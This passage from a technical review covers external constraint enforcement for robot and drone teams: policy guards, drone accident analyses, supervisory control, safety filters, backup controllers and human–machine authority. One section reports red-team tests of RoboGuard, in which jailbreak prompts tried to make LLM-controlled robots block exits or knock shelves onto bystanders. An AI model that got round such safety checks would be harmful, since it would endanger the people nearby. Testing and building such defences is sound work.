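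The planner also checks whether the instructions are feasible together. If the operator sets a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reports the problem during planning, whereas a guard that checks single actions would approve each leg of the flight until the fuel ran short. But a plan that avoids the landing zone does not physically stop an aircraft from drifting into it, so a mission could use both kinds of check.

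Miller had built only parts of the scheme. The airfield prototype handled plans and stipulations. Miller expected that adding prohibitions would require little more than an addition to the interface and a planner that respects them. The statements of value ran in a separate system that rationed battlefield radio capacity, where a commander might give ordinary weather requests an importance of 0.2 and requests from a reconnaissance task 0.8. Both systems were proofs of concept and had not been rigorously tested with human operators.

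### From attempted action to guard

KAoS has the most fully described enforcement of the three. A rule takes effect in these steps:

1. The operator writes the rule through menus. A central service looks for contradictions with existing rules and sends a copy to the guard on each robot platform.
2. A program attempts an action, such as driving to a set of coordinates. It may be the robot's own planner or a program elsewhere, because both use the same interface.
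3. The interface intercepts the command before the robot carries it out and translates it into the vocabulary of the rules.
4. The guard compares the action with the rules it has stored.
5. The interface passes the command on, blocks it, or supplements it with another action, such as a warning beep before the move.

Johnson and colleagues put the delay at around ten milliseconds for actions that a current rule concerns, and say that other actions pass without significant delay. A vehicle moving at 20 metres a second covers 20 centimetres in that time, which hardly matters at the edge of a landing zone. But a flight controller that adjusts its rotors 100 times a second has only ten milliseconds for each adjustment, and the check would use all of it. Johnson and colleagues therefore exclude balancing and similar low-level control, and reserve their method for matters that people care about,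 such as where a robot goes and how fast.

Bradshaw and colleagues stress that a component need not consent to a rule, or even have any information about it, for KAoS to enforce it. This gives KAoS an advantage over TRAC, in which a fault in an agent's decision cycle could disable the restriction along with everything else.

But a guard can check only the commands that reach it. Each make of robot needs a thin layer of code that connects its own controls to the common interface. If the maker's obstacle-avoidance code drives the wheels directly, the robot could back away from a falling crate into the closed zone without the guard intercepting the command. Whoever installs the guard therefore has to find every path by which a command can reach the motors, which is more a job for the robot's developer than for the operator.

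### Trials with robots

Johnson and colleagues first showed the mechanism in a Mars exploration scenario for NASA. A person playing an astronaut asked one of two nearby robots for a photograph. Because of an earlier task, a rule forbade that robot to move, and it was too far away to take the picture. The request therefore failed, although no rule covered photography.

The failure triggered two obligations: the robot had to notify the astronaut and, after checking that the astronaut agreed, try to pass the job to another robot with a camera. The second robot then beeped before moving, as another rule required. The robots only needed to be able to move, beep and take pictures, because the rest of their behaviour came from the rules.

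In the second trial, for the US Office of Naval Research, one person managed four wheeled robots searching for a clear lane for an amphibious landing. A robot that could not classify an object had to ask for help. If the robots lost contact, the network software could move them to restore it, but a rule required the human supervisor's approval first. The rule was there because an unexplained change of course might alarm the supervisor or harm the mission.

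After the robots had found a lane, the operator closed the area where the landing craft would assemble, and the returning robots drove around it. This was the port's landing-zone case on real machines, and it required no changes to the robots' own code. A guard that only blocks moves would have left the robots waiting at the boundary. KAoS also lets planning software look up the rules in force, so a planner can avoid a forbidden route instead of trying it and failing.

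In a larger exercise on a cluttered Navy pier, two people and five robots of different types searched for an intruder. *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a commander who formed two sub-teams during the exercise and gave each a leader. Some rules governed movement, while others required team members to acknowledge requests and report problems, or enforced the chain of command. The system could also give smoother video to a person steering a robot by hand than to someone who was only watching.

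Some rules on the pier combined several concerns. For example, when a robot drove out of radio range, the network software could require another to move and act as a relay, if that second robot was authorised to do so. This rule depends on both the state of the network and the robots' duties, so a programmer would find it awkward to put in the code that handles either one.

The trials show that outside rules can change what real robots do during a mission, at least with a handful of slow ground vehicles. They provide little evidence about reliability. Johnson and colleagues named quantitative measures as their next step after the four-robot trial, and their account of the pier exercise does not compare the team with one working without the rules. Neither trial involved a fast aircraft, for which a late or missing check has much worse consequences.

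### An aircraft told to taxi at 155 knots

Johnson and colleagues justify external checks by citing an accident involving a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance aircraft that follows a programmed plan from take-off to landing. On 6 December 1999, the aircraft landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California after trouble with the temperature of its electronics bay. When its crew commanded it to taxi, it accelerated towards 155 knots (287 km/h), could not make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* put the damage at $5.3 million, including the sensors.

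Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces the number to the planning software, whose programmers had made 155 knots the speed for descents. The software treated the leg between two consecutive waypoints as a descent, and inserted that speed, whenever their altitudes differed by more than a set amount. Two of the taxi waypoints differed by more than that. The crew did not know that the speed was in the plan.

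Nobody had foreseen that combination, but every operator knew that the aircraft should taxi slowly. An onboard guard could have compared the commanded speed with a taxi limit and rejected any command that exceeded it, whatever the command's source. External checks are most useful in cases like this, because the person who writes the limit needs to know only what is unsafe, whereas the planner's programmers would have had to predict every way their software could produce an unsafe speed.

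The limit would have to depend on context, since the same aircraft must go fast on the ground to take off. The guard would therefore have to distinguish taxiing from a take-off run, and its information could be wrong. Williams describes a Navy Fire Scout helicopter that was hovering at about 500 feet when damaged antennas produced an altitude reading of two feet. After the command to land, it descended two feet, and the control system then treated it as having landed and shut down the engine. A rule against stopping the engine in flight would not have saved the helicopter if the guard had relied on the same altimeter. The guard would have needed a second source of information, such as satellite positioning or a switch on the landing gear.

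### Checking on the vehicle or from a distance

A guard can also run at the ground station. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a standard design from computer networks in which an enforcement point beside the resource sends each request to a central decision point and waits for the answer. The rules are all in one place, so a change applies immediately to every new request, but each check requires a round trip over the radio.

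For a vehicle on its way to a closed zone, the cost is a matter of simple mechanics. If *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it starts to brake and *a* its deceleration, the distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. At 20 metres a second, with braking at 4 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 400 / 8 = 50 metres. The total depends on where the check runs:

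| Where the check runs | Delay | Travelled before braking | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground station | 2 s | 40 m | 50 m | 90 m |
| On the vehicle | 0.01 s | 0.2 m | 50 m | 50.2 m |

The operator has to add this distance to the closed area as a margin. For a circular landing zone with a radius of 50 metres, vehicles would have to start reacting 140 metres from the centre with a remote check and about 100 metres with a local one. The larger circle has almost twice the area, and in a crowded port it may include quays that somebody wants to survey. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, so it has to turn away. If it turns with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, its turning radius is *v*² / *a* = 100 metres, so an aircraft heading straight at the boundary needs a margin of about 100 metres with a local check and 140 metres with a remote one.

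Some constraints can't be enforced using only one vehicle's own data. To keep two aircraft apart, a guard on one of them needs the other's position, which arrives by radio with a delay. Rules about the team, such as keeping one aircraft over the breakwater, also depend on data from other vehicles. A sensible division of work is for the supervisory agent to turn team-wide limits into simple limits for each vehicle, such as a block of airspace, and for a guard on board to check those limits on its own.

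### Old rules after a lost link

KAoS stores its rules centrally and sends copies to the guards, so a robot can still follow them when its link fails. With a purely central check, a vehicle out of contact would have to either block every action or allow every action. However, the local copies can lag behind the operator's decisions.

Suppose a ground robot passes behind a collapsed shed at 14:00 and loses its signal. At 14:05 the operator closes the landing zone. The robot's guard is working correctly, but it still enforces the 14:00 rules and lets the robot drive into the zone. If the operator had instead lifted a closure, the robot would still respect it, which would only delay the robot. Missing a new prohibition is therefore more dangerous than missing a new permission, and a system can be designed to use this difference.

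A supervisory agent can put a time limit on a robot's permission to work in a zone, an arrangement often used in computer networks and known as a lease. For example, the permission might last five minutes, with the agent renewing it while the link holds. If no renewal arrives in time, the robot drives to a waiting place agreed beforehand rather than stopping where it is, which might be inside the zone. If that drive takes at most two minutes, the operator can be confident that the zone is clear seven minutes after closing it, even without hearing from the robot. A shorter lease would clear the zone sooner but would interrupt work whenever the radio dropped out briefly.

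Guards should also confirm that they have received each rule change. The supervisory agent can then show the operator that five vehicles have received the closure and one has not, and the helicopter crew can decide whether to wait. Moving another robot to restore the link, as on the pier, shortens the time a vehicle goes without the new rules. The relay robot also needs the current rules, or it may position itself inside the closed zone.

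Outdated commands can also cause damage. Williams describes an accident involving the US Army's Shadow, a small surveillance aircraft. After one Shadow was damaged in a failed automatic landing, its crew sent a command to stop its engine. The aircraft's antenna was broken, so it never received the command, and the ground station's software kept waiting for an acknowledgement. When the same station took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land, that aircraft received the pending command, its engine stopped, and it crashed. The crew had skipped checklist items, and their display did not clearly show that the command was still pending. If the command had included the first aircraft's name and an expiry time, a guard on the second aircraft could have rejected it for either reason. Constraints sent over the same kind of link also need to name the intended vehicle and include an expiry time.

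### Rules from ordinary English

Operators in a hurry would rather speak than fill in menus, and the developers of KAoS worked towards spoken instructions early. In *Coordinated Operations in Mixed Teams of Humans and Robots*, Johnson, Intlekofer and colleagues made two-way spoken dialogue a design aim alongside gestures on a screen. The people on the pier used natural language to form teams, appoint leaders and assign tasks. Bradshaw and colleagues later mention work on translating written documents into the vocabulary of KAoS. However, their accounts of the robot trials do not report how many instructions the software misunderstood.

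Large language models have made the translation far easier to attempt. Recent systems differ in what happens after the model reads the instruction. COLA leaves its safety conditions in English for the model to interpret, while GURU uses a separate rules engine for checking, which makes it more like TRAC and KAoS. COLA's four flights are too few to estimate an error rate, though its refusals to take control were at least evident when they happened.

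The translation can still be wrong. "Keep everyone out of the landing zone until the helicopter has gone" contains an actor, an action, a place and an end time, and the model has to get all four right. Suppose it gets each right 98% of the time and the errors are independent. A whole rule is then correct with probability 0.98⁴, or about 92%, and the chance that ten such rules are all correct is about 45%. Developers should therefore measure accuracy on complete missions, because accuracy on single words or fields makes a translator look much safer.

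People also notice some wrong rules sooner than others. If the model takes "everyone" to include the rescue crew's own drone, the drone stops and its pilot complains. But if it applies the rule only to aircraft, nobody notices until a ground robot drives under the helicopter. A guard cannot catch this second error, because it enforces the rule it received. The supervisory agent can help by drawing the closed area on the map and listing the vehicles covered before the rule takes effect. This adds a few seconds to each new rule, but an operator who sees four aircraft and no ground robots on the list has a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

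## Supervisors that provably forbid no more than necessary

A guard enforces rules that people write, and people can overlook how a permitted action leads to a forbidden result. Alternatively, people can describe what a vehicle can do and what must never happen, and an algorithm can work out which actions to block. If the description is right, the vehicle provably stays within its limits. Some of these methods also come with a proof that any more permissive supervisor would be unsafe.

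### What a supervisor can and cannot block

In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisors for discrete-event systems. Such a system is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them through events. A drone's states might include "at base" and "over the quay", with take-off as an event. Their supervisor is a program that tracks events and blocks some of those that could come next. It can block a take-off, but not a gust of wind, a motor fault or a drop in battery charge.

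This difference determines which limits a supervisor can enforce. Liu, Cai and Li (2017), in *On Scalable Supervisory Control of Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems*, give the standard condition, which theorists call controllability. In simpler letters than theirs, let *L* be all the sequences of events that the vehicle can produce, *P* the sequences that the supervisor permits (including unfinished ones), and *U* the events that it cannot block. Let *PU* be the sequences that result from adding one unblockable event to a permitted sequence. The condition is

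*PU* ∩ *L* ⊆ *P*

In words: if an unblockable event can follow a permitted sequence, the longer sequence must belong to the permitted behaviour too.

Many supervisors may satisfy this condition, including one that never lets the aircraft take off. The most useful is the maximally permissive supervisor, which allows every sequence that any correct supervisor would allow. Only one such supervisor exists for a given model and limit. If two supervisors are correct, a third that allows whatever either of them allows is also correct, because any unblockable event that follows a permitted sequence was already acceptable under the supervisor that permitted the sequence. Combining all correct supervisors in this way therefore gives the maximally permissive one.

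Designers usually also require that the vehicle can always finish its task. Without this requirement, a supervisor could keep an aircraft safe by leading it somewhere with no permitted way home.

### Wind at the edge of the landing zone

At the port, the operator wants to keep aircraft out of the helicopter's landing zone. A very simple model has three positions (far from the zone, at its edge and inside it) and four events:

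| Event | From | To | Can the supervisor block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Far | Edge | Yes |
| Withdraw | Edge | Far | Yes |
| Enter | Edge | Inside | Yes |
| Gust | Edge | Inside | No |

The obvious rule is to block "enter". A guard with that rule would let the aircraft fly to the edge, where a gust could push it in. The rule fails the condition above, because it permits "approach" but not "approach, gust", and the supervisor cannot block the gust. An algorithm finds the right restriction by working backwards:

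1. It strikes out the forbidden position, inside.
2. It strikes out every position from which an unblockable event leads to a struck-out one. A gust leads from the edge to the inside, so the edge goes too.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes. No unblockable event leads out of the far position, so that one stays.
4. It blocks every event that leads from a remaining position to a struck-out one, which here means "approach".

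The aircraft has to stay far from the zone because a supervisor that allowed even one approach could not rule out an entry. If a warehouse sheltered the eastern edge from the wind, the designer could model that edge as a separate position with no gust, and the algorithm would let the aircraft approach there.

The algorithm also shows when no supervisor can help. If the operator closes the zone while an aircraft is at the edge, the aircraft starts in a position that the algorithm has struck out. The operator can order it to withdraw, but nobody can guarantee that it gets away before the next gust.

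These guarantees hold only for the model. If the designer leaves out wind, the supervisor can be proven correct and still allow the aircraft to fly at the edge, where a real gust could push it into the forbidden area. The model also doesn't include probabilities, so the supervisor forbids the edge whether a modeled gust comes every minute or once in ten years.

### Planning at two levels of detail

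A model that lists every turn and sensor setting soon becomes too large to search. In *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018) describe an agent at two levels, with broad actions at one and the detailed steps that carry them out at the other. They prove that, under certain conditions, a designer can compute the supervisor for the broad actions first, then fill in the steps for each action separately, and still forbid no more than a supervisor computed directly from the detailed model would.

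Their example is a delivery from a warehouse to a café. The supervisor must ensure that an express shipment arrives and is never delayed. One road out of the first junction leads to a place where bad weather or roadworks may delay the shipment, and the supervisor can't prevent either. As with the edge of the landing zone, it has to block that road, even though the shipment might well have got through on time.

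In the broad description, the two kinds of delay become one event and the roads become routes. The broad supervisor first rules out the risky route. The detailed computation then searches only for ways to drive the safe routes, and it leaves a choice between two roads on the last stretch. At each step it looks ahead one broad action instead of searching the whole journey.

The main condition is that the broad model correctly classifies which events a supervisor can block. Suppose an aircraft at the port can "land on pad 1" or "land on pad 2", and the broad model lists both as blockable. In the detailed model, both begin with the same descent, after which the wind determines which pad the aircraft reaches. The broad supervisor could then permit pad 1 and forbid pad 2, but no detailed supervisor could do this, because blocking the descent would rule out both. Banihashemi and colleagues exclude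 such cases through their conditions, which also require every detailed sequence to correspond to exactly one sequence of broad actions. They prove theorems and give a worked example, but they did not measure how much computing time the method saves on a real robot.

### Why more vehicles mean far more states

A supervisor for a team needs a state for each combination of the members' states. In *Motion Programs for Multi-Agent Control*, Martin and Egerstedt model two robots with two states each as one machine with four states. The designer marks the combinations in which one robot depends on data it is not allowed to receive, and the supervisor disables the events that lead to those combinations.

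Four states are easy to check, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Six vehicles with the three positions of the landing-zone model have 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If each vehicle's model also includes four battery levels and five tasks, it has 60 states, and the team has about 47 billion. Adding or losing a vehicle also means computing the supervisor again.

Liu and colleagues avoid both problems when the vehicles are alike. They give corresponding events the same label, so that "aircraft 1 takes off" and "aircraft 2 takes off" both become "an aircraft takes off". They then compute a supervisor from the resulting template and translate it back to the original labels. The supervisor's size does not depend on the number of vehicles, and it still works after a vehicle fails or joins.

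However, this supervisor may forbid more than necessary. The designer decides in advance how many members of a group may work at the same time. A low number keeps the supervisor small but rules out some harmless combinations. The method also requires that members of a group share no events and that the rule being enforced does not depend on which member does what. The port's landing-zone rule qualifies because it applies to every aircraft equally. The relay rule singles out one aircraft, which would have to form its own group. Later work extended the method to supervisors that cannot observe every event, according to *Deciding Relabeling Observation Consistency in Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems* (2026).

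*Model Predictive Supervisory Control for Hierarchical and Distributed UAS Traffic Management* (Loures, Raffo and Pena, 2026) uses templates to direct delivery drones over a city. The map consists of locations joined by air corridors. Each drone carries a copy of the same supervisor, which covers its battery, its tasks and the map. A traffic-management program tracks which locations are occupied or closed and broadcasts a list of forbidden moves. Each drone then plans a few steps ahead using the remaining moves, weighing energy, time and progress. It takes the first step and plans again.

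On a map with nine locations and two drones, a single supervisor for the whole system had 444,816 states and took 117.7 seconds to compute. The layered version had 570 states, about 780 times fewer, and would grow with a larger map but not with more drones. In simulated flights, the two drones completed all four of their missions, and four drones on a map with 19 locations completed five out of six.

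The traffic model includes closing a location as an event, so an operator can close one during the flight without recomputing the supervisor. A drone already at that location, like the ground robot at the port, needs a separate obligation to leave.

The safety argument requires every drone to have the current list of forbidden moves, so it can fail if a drone loses its link. It covers collisions and closures but does not guarantee that every mission makes progress. Two drones that each need the other's location could wait indefinitely without breaking a rule, while their batteries run down. Loures and colleagues leave critical low-battery cases to future work.

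### Filters for speed and direction

"At the edge" is a crude description of a moving aircraft because it leaves out speed and direction. An aircraft ten metres from the zone may already be unable to stop if it is approaching fast, but is in no danger if it is flying away. For continuous motion, engineers use a safety filter, which checks the commanded speed and direction many times a second and changes them only when they would break a limit.

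The simplest limit ties the speed of approach to the distance that remains. If *d* is the distance to the boundary and *v* the speed towards it, the filter requires

*v* ≤ *γd*

where *γ* is a constant that the designer chooses. With *γ* = 0.2 per second, an aircraft 50 metres away may approach at 10 metres a second, and one 10 metres away at only 2. An aircraft that always approached as fast as the filter allowed would be 18 metres away after five seconds and 7 metres away after ten. It would keep getting closer without ever arriving. Engineers call this kind of condition a control barrier function.

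When a command breaks the limit, the filter replaces it with the closest command within the limit. In symbols, it minimises ‖*u* − *u*₀‖², where *u*₀ is the original command and *u* is the one it passes on. Suppose an aircraft 50 metres from the zone receives a command to fly at 12 metres a second towards it and 5 metres a second along its edge. The filter reduces the 12 to 10 and leaves the 5 unchanged.

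The smallest change to a command is not the same as the fewest possible restrictions, because the limit itself may be stricter than safety requires. An aircraft that can brake at 4 metres per second squared can stop within a distance *d* from any speed up to √(2 × 4 × *d*). The two limits compare as follows:

| Distance to the zone | Limit with *γ* = 0.2 | Highest speed from which it can stop |
|---|---|---|
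| 50 m | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 20 m | 4 m/s | 12.6 m/s |
| 5 m | 1 m/s | 6.3 m/s |

The limit based on braking gives the aircraft more freedom but depends on an accurate braking figure. If a heavy load halves the aircraft's braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres a second and crosses the boundary. From 10 metres a second it needs only 25 metres, so the stricter limit still protects the zone.

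The filter also depends on the measured distance. If satellite positioning places the aircraft 5 metres further from the zone than it really is, the filter still permits an approach at 1 metre a second when the aircraft is on the boundary. The aircraft can then fly almost 5 metres into the zone. The operator can allow for this by drawing the zone's boundary 5 metres further out.

Wind is easier to handle here than in the three-position model. If gusts can push the aircraft towards the zone at up to 3 metres a second, the filter subtracts 3 from the permitted speed. Within 15 metres of the boundary the result is negative, so the aircraft has to fly away from the zone to offset the wind. As long as it can fly faster than the wind, it can work much closer to the edge than the three-position supervisor allowed, because this model accounts for the aircraft flying against the gust.

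### A backup controller ready to take over

Another design keeps a second controller ready to take over the whole vehicle in an emergency, whereas a filter corrects individual commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the original version, the Simplex architecture, as a capable but unverified controller paired with a simple, verifiable one. The capable controller, which may be a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the aircraft to safety from where it is about to be, and switches control to it before that becomes impossible.

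The proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so engineers don't have to verify the capable controller. For an aircraft near the landing zone, the backup might only brake and hover, which is far easier to analyse than a planner that decides what to photograph. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) notes that the approach has also entered drone practice through an industry standard, ASTM F3269.

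The backup determines how much freedom the capable controller gets. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that the monitor has to switch to the backup as soon as the vehicle leaves the region from which engineers have certified a recovery. If the engineers' analysis was cautious, that region is small, and the backup often takes over unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues' system recalculates the region during operation to fit the circumstances and chooses among several backups. It kept a path-following robot safe in simulations and hardware experiments, including when they introduced faults. They also note that filters can make a vehicle chatter, meaning that its commands jump rapidly back and forth.

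### Keeping a whole team safe

As recently as August 2026, *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* described the use of Simplex designs for several vehicles at once as unexplored. Using them this way is difficult because limits that work for each pair of vehicles can fail for three.

Suppose three ground robots are in line on a quay too narrow for them to pass one another. They can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and must stay 2 metres apart. The middle robot is standing still, and the outer two are approaching it at 3 metres a second from 6 metres away on either side. Each outer robot therefore has 4 metres to spare. Over that distance, two robots can safely close at up to √(2 × 2 × 4) = 4 metres a second if both use their full acceleration to avoid each other, so each pair passes the test. But an outer robot needs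 4.5 metres to stop. Even if both outer robots brake as hard as they can, they end up 3 metres apart, and the middle robot needs 4 metres between them to keep its distance from both. The limit for each pair relied on the middle robot moving away from the outer one, which it can't do for both pairs at once.

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such traps exist even for robots that can move sideways. Planning with a fixed safety factor doesn't remove them. Even if every robot counts on only half of its real braking, a chain of four can still get trapped.

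Wu and colleagues also studied two simpler failures. A filter may lack a constraint that applies to a new type of robot, or it may overestimate how hard that robot can brake. Like KAoS, their system uses an ontology to work out which rules apply. If the ontology lists a heavy drone as a kind of drone, the heavy drone inherits the rule about keeping away from people. It inherits the ordinary drone's braking figure only if it can brake at least as hard.

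They tested this in a simulated warehouse with eight robots, or 32 in the largest scenario, among people who ignored them. With types of robot or cargo that the designers had not planned for, a filter with hand-written tables let a robot get too close to something in 89–100% of runs. With the ontology, this happened in 20–40% of those runs, and in 70% of the runs with 32 robots. Every remaining violation occurred after one robot's limits had contradicted each other. Most of these violations were small, and in more than half of them the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began, which suggests that people often walked up to it.

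A cruder remedy was to have the hand-written tables treat every unknown robot like the weakest and most restricted known one. Violations were then slightly rarer than with the ontology in every scenario, but with new types of robot, the team made only 65% as many deliveries.

Wu and colleagues' proof also requires that a vehicle have some margin left when a new constraint takes effect. Hazardous cargo has to stay further from people, so their software postpones picking it up until the robot is far enough from them. An operator who closes a landing zone for an arriving helicopter may not be able to wait. The guarantee does not cover an aircraft that is heading for the zone too fast when it closes, and the supervisory agent should report that aircraft to the operator.

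Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, avoid the trap by never letting a team reach a position from which it cannot stop safely. Each robot has a stopping manoeuvre suited to its wheels and steering. Every twentieth of a second, the filter does the following:

1. It groups robots that are close to one another, directly or through others in between.
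2. It predicts where the desired commands would take the group in one step, and whether every neighbouring pair could still stop safely from there.
3. If not, it mixes the stopping manoeuvre into the commands in growing proportions, and applies the first mixture that passes.
4. If no mixture passes, the whole group carries out the stopping manoeuvre, which is safe because the previous step kept it available.

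All robots in a group use the same proportion. When Kim and colleagues let each robot choose its own, combinations of individually safe choices failed in 26 of 50 trials with 30 robots.

With the shared proportion, there were no violations in 150 simulated trials with 10, 20 or 30 robots of five types. The results with 30 robots show what this cost:

| Filter | Robots that arrived in time | Trials with a violation |
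|---|---|---|
| Barrier limits only | 90.2% | 86% |
| Backup, with one braking model for all types | 75.8% | 28% |
| Backup, with each type's own braking model | 85.6% | 0% |

The team became much safer while losing fewer than five arrivals in a hundred. The middle row shows the effect of giving the same filter an inaccurate model of how some robots stop. In a physical test, five small robots crossed a shared space at up to 0.3 metres a second without colliding, but they collided when the researchers left out the backup.

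The proof requires that robots can already stop safely when they first come within range of one another. It also requires that a stopped robot is safe, which is true of ground robots and hovering drones but not of fixed-wing aircraft. A fixed-wing aircraft would need a different backup, such as circling in reserved airspace, and a new proof.

### Plans written by language models

A filter can also correct a robot that follows a language model's plan, because it does not depend on where a command comes from. In *CoPlanVLM* (2026), vision-language models plan paths for a team of robots, and an ordinary filter then makes the smallest change to the robots' commands that keeps each robot clear of its teammate and the nearest obstacle. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of security threats and defences, lists such filters alongside software that predicts where an action could take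 the robot and rejects the action if any of those places is unsafe.

But a filter that prevents collisions would let a robot park in front of an emergency exit. To catch that, the software has to take account of what places and objects are for. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard for this purpose. It combines a language model with a formal check:

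1. A designer writes general rules, such as avoiding hazardous areas and not harming anyone.
2. During the mission, a language model reads these rules together with the robot's current map. It turns them into constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never go to region 3". This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot talk it out of the rules.
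3. A conventional program turns the constraints into a machine with states and events, much like those above, and runs the proposed plan through it step by step.
4. If the plan ends in an acceptable state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with one that meets the constraints.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The requests included blocking an exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. In simulation, the strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard succeeded 92.3% of the time against the unprotected robot and 2.3% against the protected one. When attackers could see everything inside RoboGuard and adapt to it, they succeeded 5.2% of the time. The protected robot still carried out all of its harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every attack.

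RoboGuard also has a proof of safety, but it guarantees only that the final plan satisfies the constraints the language model wrote, which may not be the ones the designer wanted. The failures came from writing these constraints, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can serve as a weapon. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8% when it did not. The experiments used GPT-4o, as COLA did, so a current model might miss fewer constraints.

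RoboGuard depends on its map as much as on its model. In one trial, the researchers told the robot to find a person and run into them. At first the map showed nobody, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint and stopped the approach. It would not have added the constraint if the camera had missed the person. Temporal logic also doesn't account for braking distances, so a moving robot needs a filter as well.

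RoboGuard and most filters protect one robot at a time, so they do not cover duties that a team shares. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) presents a monitor for shared duties, tested so far only in simulation. When radio losses leave too little evidence, the monitor reports "unknown" instead of treating the duty as met. If the port's relay aircraft stopped transmitting, an operator with such a monitor would at least know that the aircraft's position was unconfirmed.

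## Who may decide, override or change a constraint

A guard or supervisor enforces the constraints it holds no matter who set them, so an operator's control over a team depends on who may add constraints, who may lift them, and whose command takes effect when two parties try to control the same vehicle. Designers decide some of this before a mission, but people and software can also change who has authority while the vehicles are moving.

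### Three grades of control

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, divide authority over a resource into three grades. Each grade describes what one party, human or software, can do against another:

- Access: the party may use the resource for its own goals, but has to wait if the other party is using it.
- Pre-emption: the party may take the resource from the other whenever it needs to.
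- Guaranteed control: once the party has the resource, the other cannot take it away.

Take the steering of one aircraft at the port, with the operator and the vehicle agent as the two parties. The operator wants the aircraft to turn, and the vehicle agent is flying it:

| Operator | Vehicle agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | The operator waits until the vehicle agent releases the steering |
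| Pre-emption | Access | The aircraft turns at once |
| Access | Pre-emption | The operator waits, and may lose the steering again at any moment |
| Pre-emption | Pre-emption | The aircraft turns, and the vehicle agent may turn it straight back |
| Guaranteed control | No access | The aircraft turns, and the vehicle agent cannot intervene |
| No access | Guaranteed control | The operator's command has no effect |

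Giving one party more control reduces the other's. Suppose the operator and the vehicle agent both have access to the steering, and the designer then gives the operator pre-emption. The vehicle agent still has access, but the operator can now interrupt its turns. If the operator then gets guaranteed control, the vehicle agent loses the steering altogether, even when the operator is not using it, and cannot swerve around a crane that the operator has overlooked. Giving the operator more authority is therefore not always safer. Equal authority also causes problems. If both have access, each has to wait for the other, and if both have pre-emption, they can keep taking the steering from each other indefinitely.

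Authority also applies only between a particular pair of parties. An operator may have pre-emption over a supervisory agent but not over a vehicle's collision avoidance. At the port, each vehicle involves three parties: the operator, the supervisory agent and the vehicle's own agent. If steering and camera are separate resources, the designer must settle 36 relationships for the six vehicles (3 pairs × 6 vehicles × 2 resources).

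Some changes of authority are planned, but Tessier and Dehais also list unexpected ones. A person may take over after noticing a fault. Software may take over because the person's command would break a limit or because the radio link is failing. In the worst case, nobody has authority, as when an autopilot disconnects and the crew does not notice.

The list of active constraints is also a resource, and the same grades of control apply to it. If only the operator can edit the list, the operator has guaranteed control of it. If the supervisory agent can edit it too, each can undo the other's changes. An agent with no authority to steer an aircraft can still send it into the landing zone by lifting the closure, if the aircraft's own plan leads there.

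### Who changes how much the machine decides

Researchers use three names for arrangements in which a machine's freedom varies during a mission. In adjustable autonomy, only the operator can change it. In adaptive autonomy, only the machine can, for instance by asking for help when it has trouble. In mixed initiative, either can. Writers sometimes use the names interchangeably.

Adaptive autonomy reacts faster than a person would, and designers can specify it in detail for situations they have planned for. But the operator can intervene only where the design anticipates it, so it works poorly when the machine fails to detect its own error. Adjustable autonomy lets the operator foresee trouble and take over early, but it is less effective when the operator is slow or mistaken. Tessier and Dehais judge mixed initiative the most promising, if designers tune it properly. They also point out that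 one system they review lets people and software compare their decisions and detect disagreements, but has no rule for whose decision then has priority.

They also object that designers tend to treat the operator as an infallible last resort. A machine that hands a problem to a person should have some estimate of whether that person can deal with it, but few of the systems they reviewed had one.

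DroneResponse, a system for emergency services, is an example of adjustable autonomy. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe a river rescue that they worked out with firefighters. Each drone has a role, such as searching, tracking or delivering, and each role carries permissions that people can change at run time. The drone's software checks these permissions before it makes a decision. If a drone with the right permission detects a possible victim, it may start tracking at once and inform the other drones. Without that permission, it first asks a person to confirm the sighting.

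Operators might grant the permission to a drone that has classified objects accurately so far, and withdraw it in weather that the drone's vision model was not trained on. They can therefore choose separately for each drone and each kind of decision, which a single level for the whole team would not allow.

People can also change a drone's decision without changing its permissions or giving it an order, by editing the data it uses. In the river rescue, a drone decides whether to call for a flotation device by comparing the rescue boat's arrival time with the time a delivery would take. If a delivery takes three minutes and the boat's estimated arrival is five minutes away, the drone calls for the device. If the boat's crew corrects the estimate to two minutes, the drone no longer needs to. When a designer restricts who may issue commands but lets anyone edit the data behind them, people can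 get around the restriction.

### PACT and the idea of a contract

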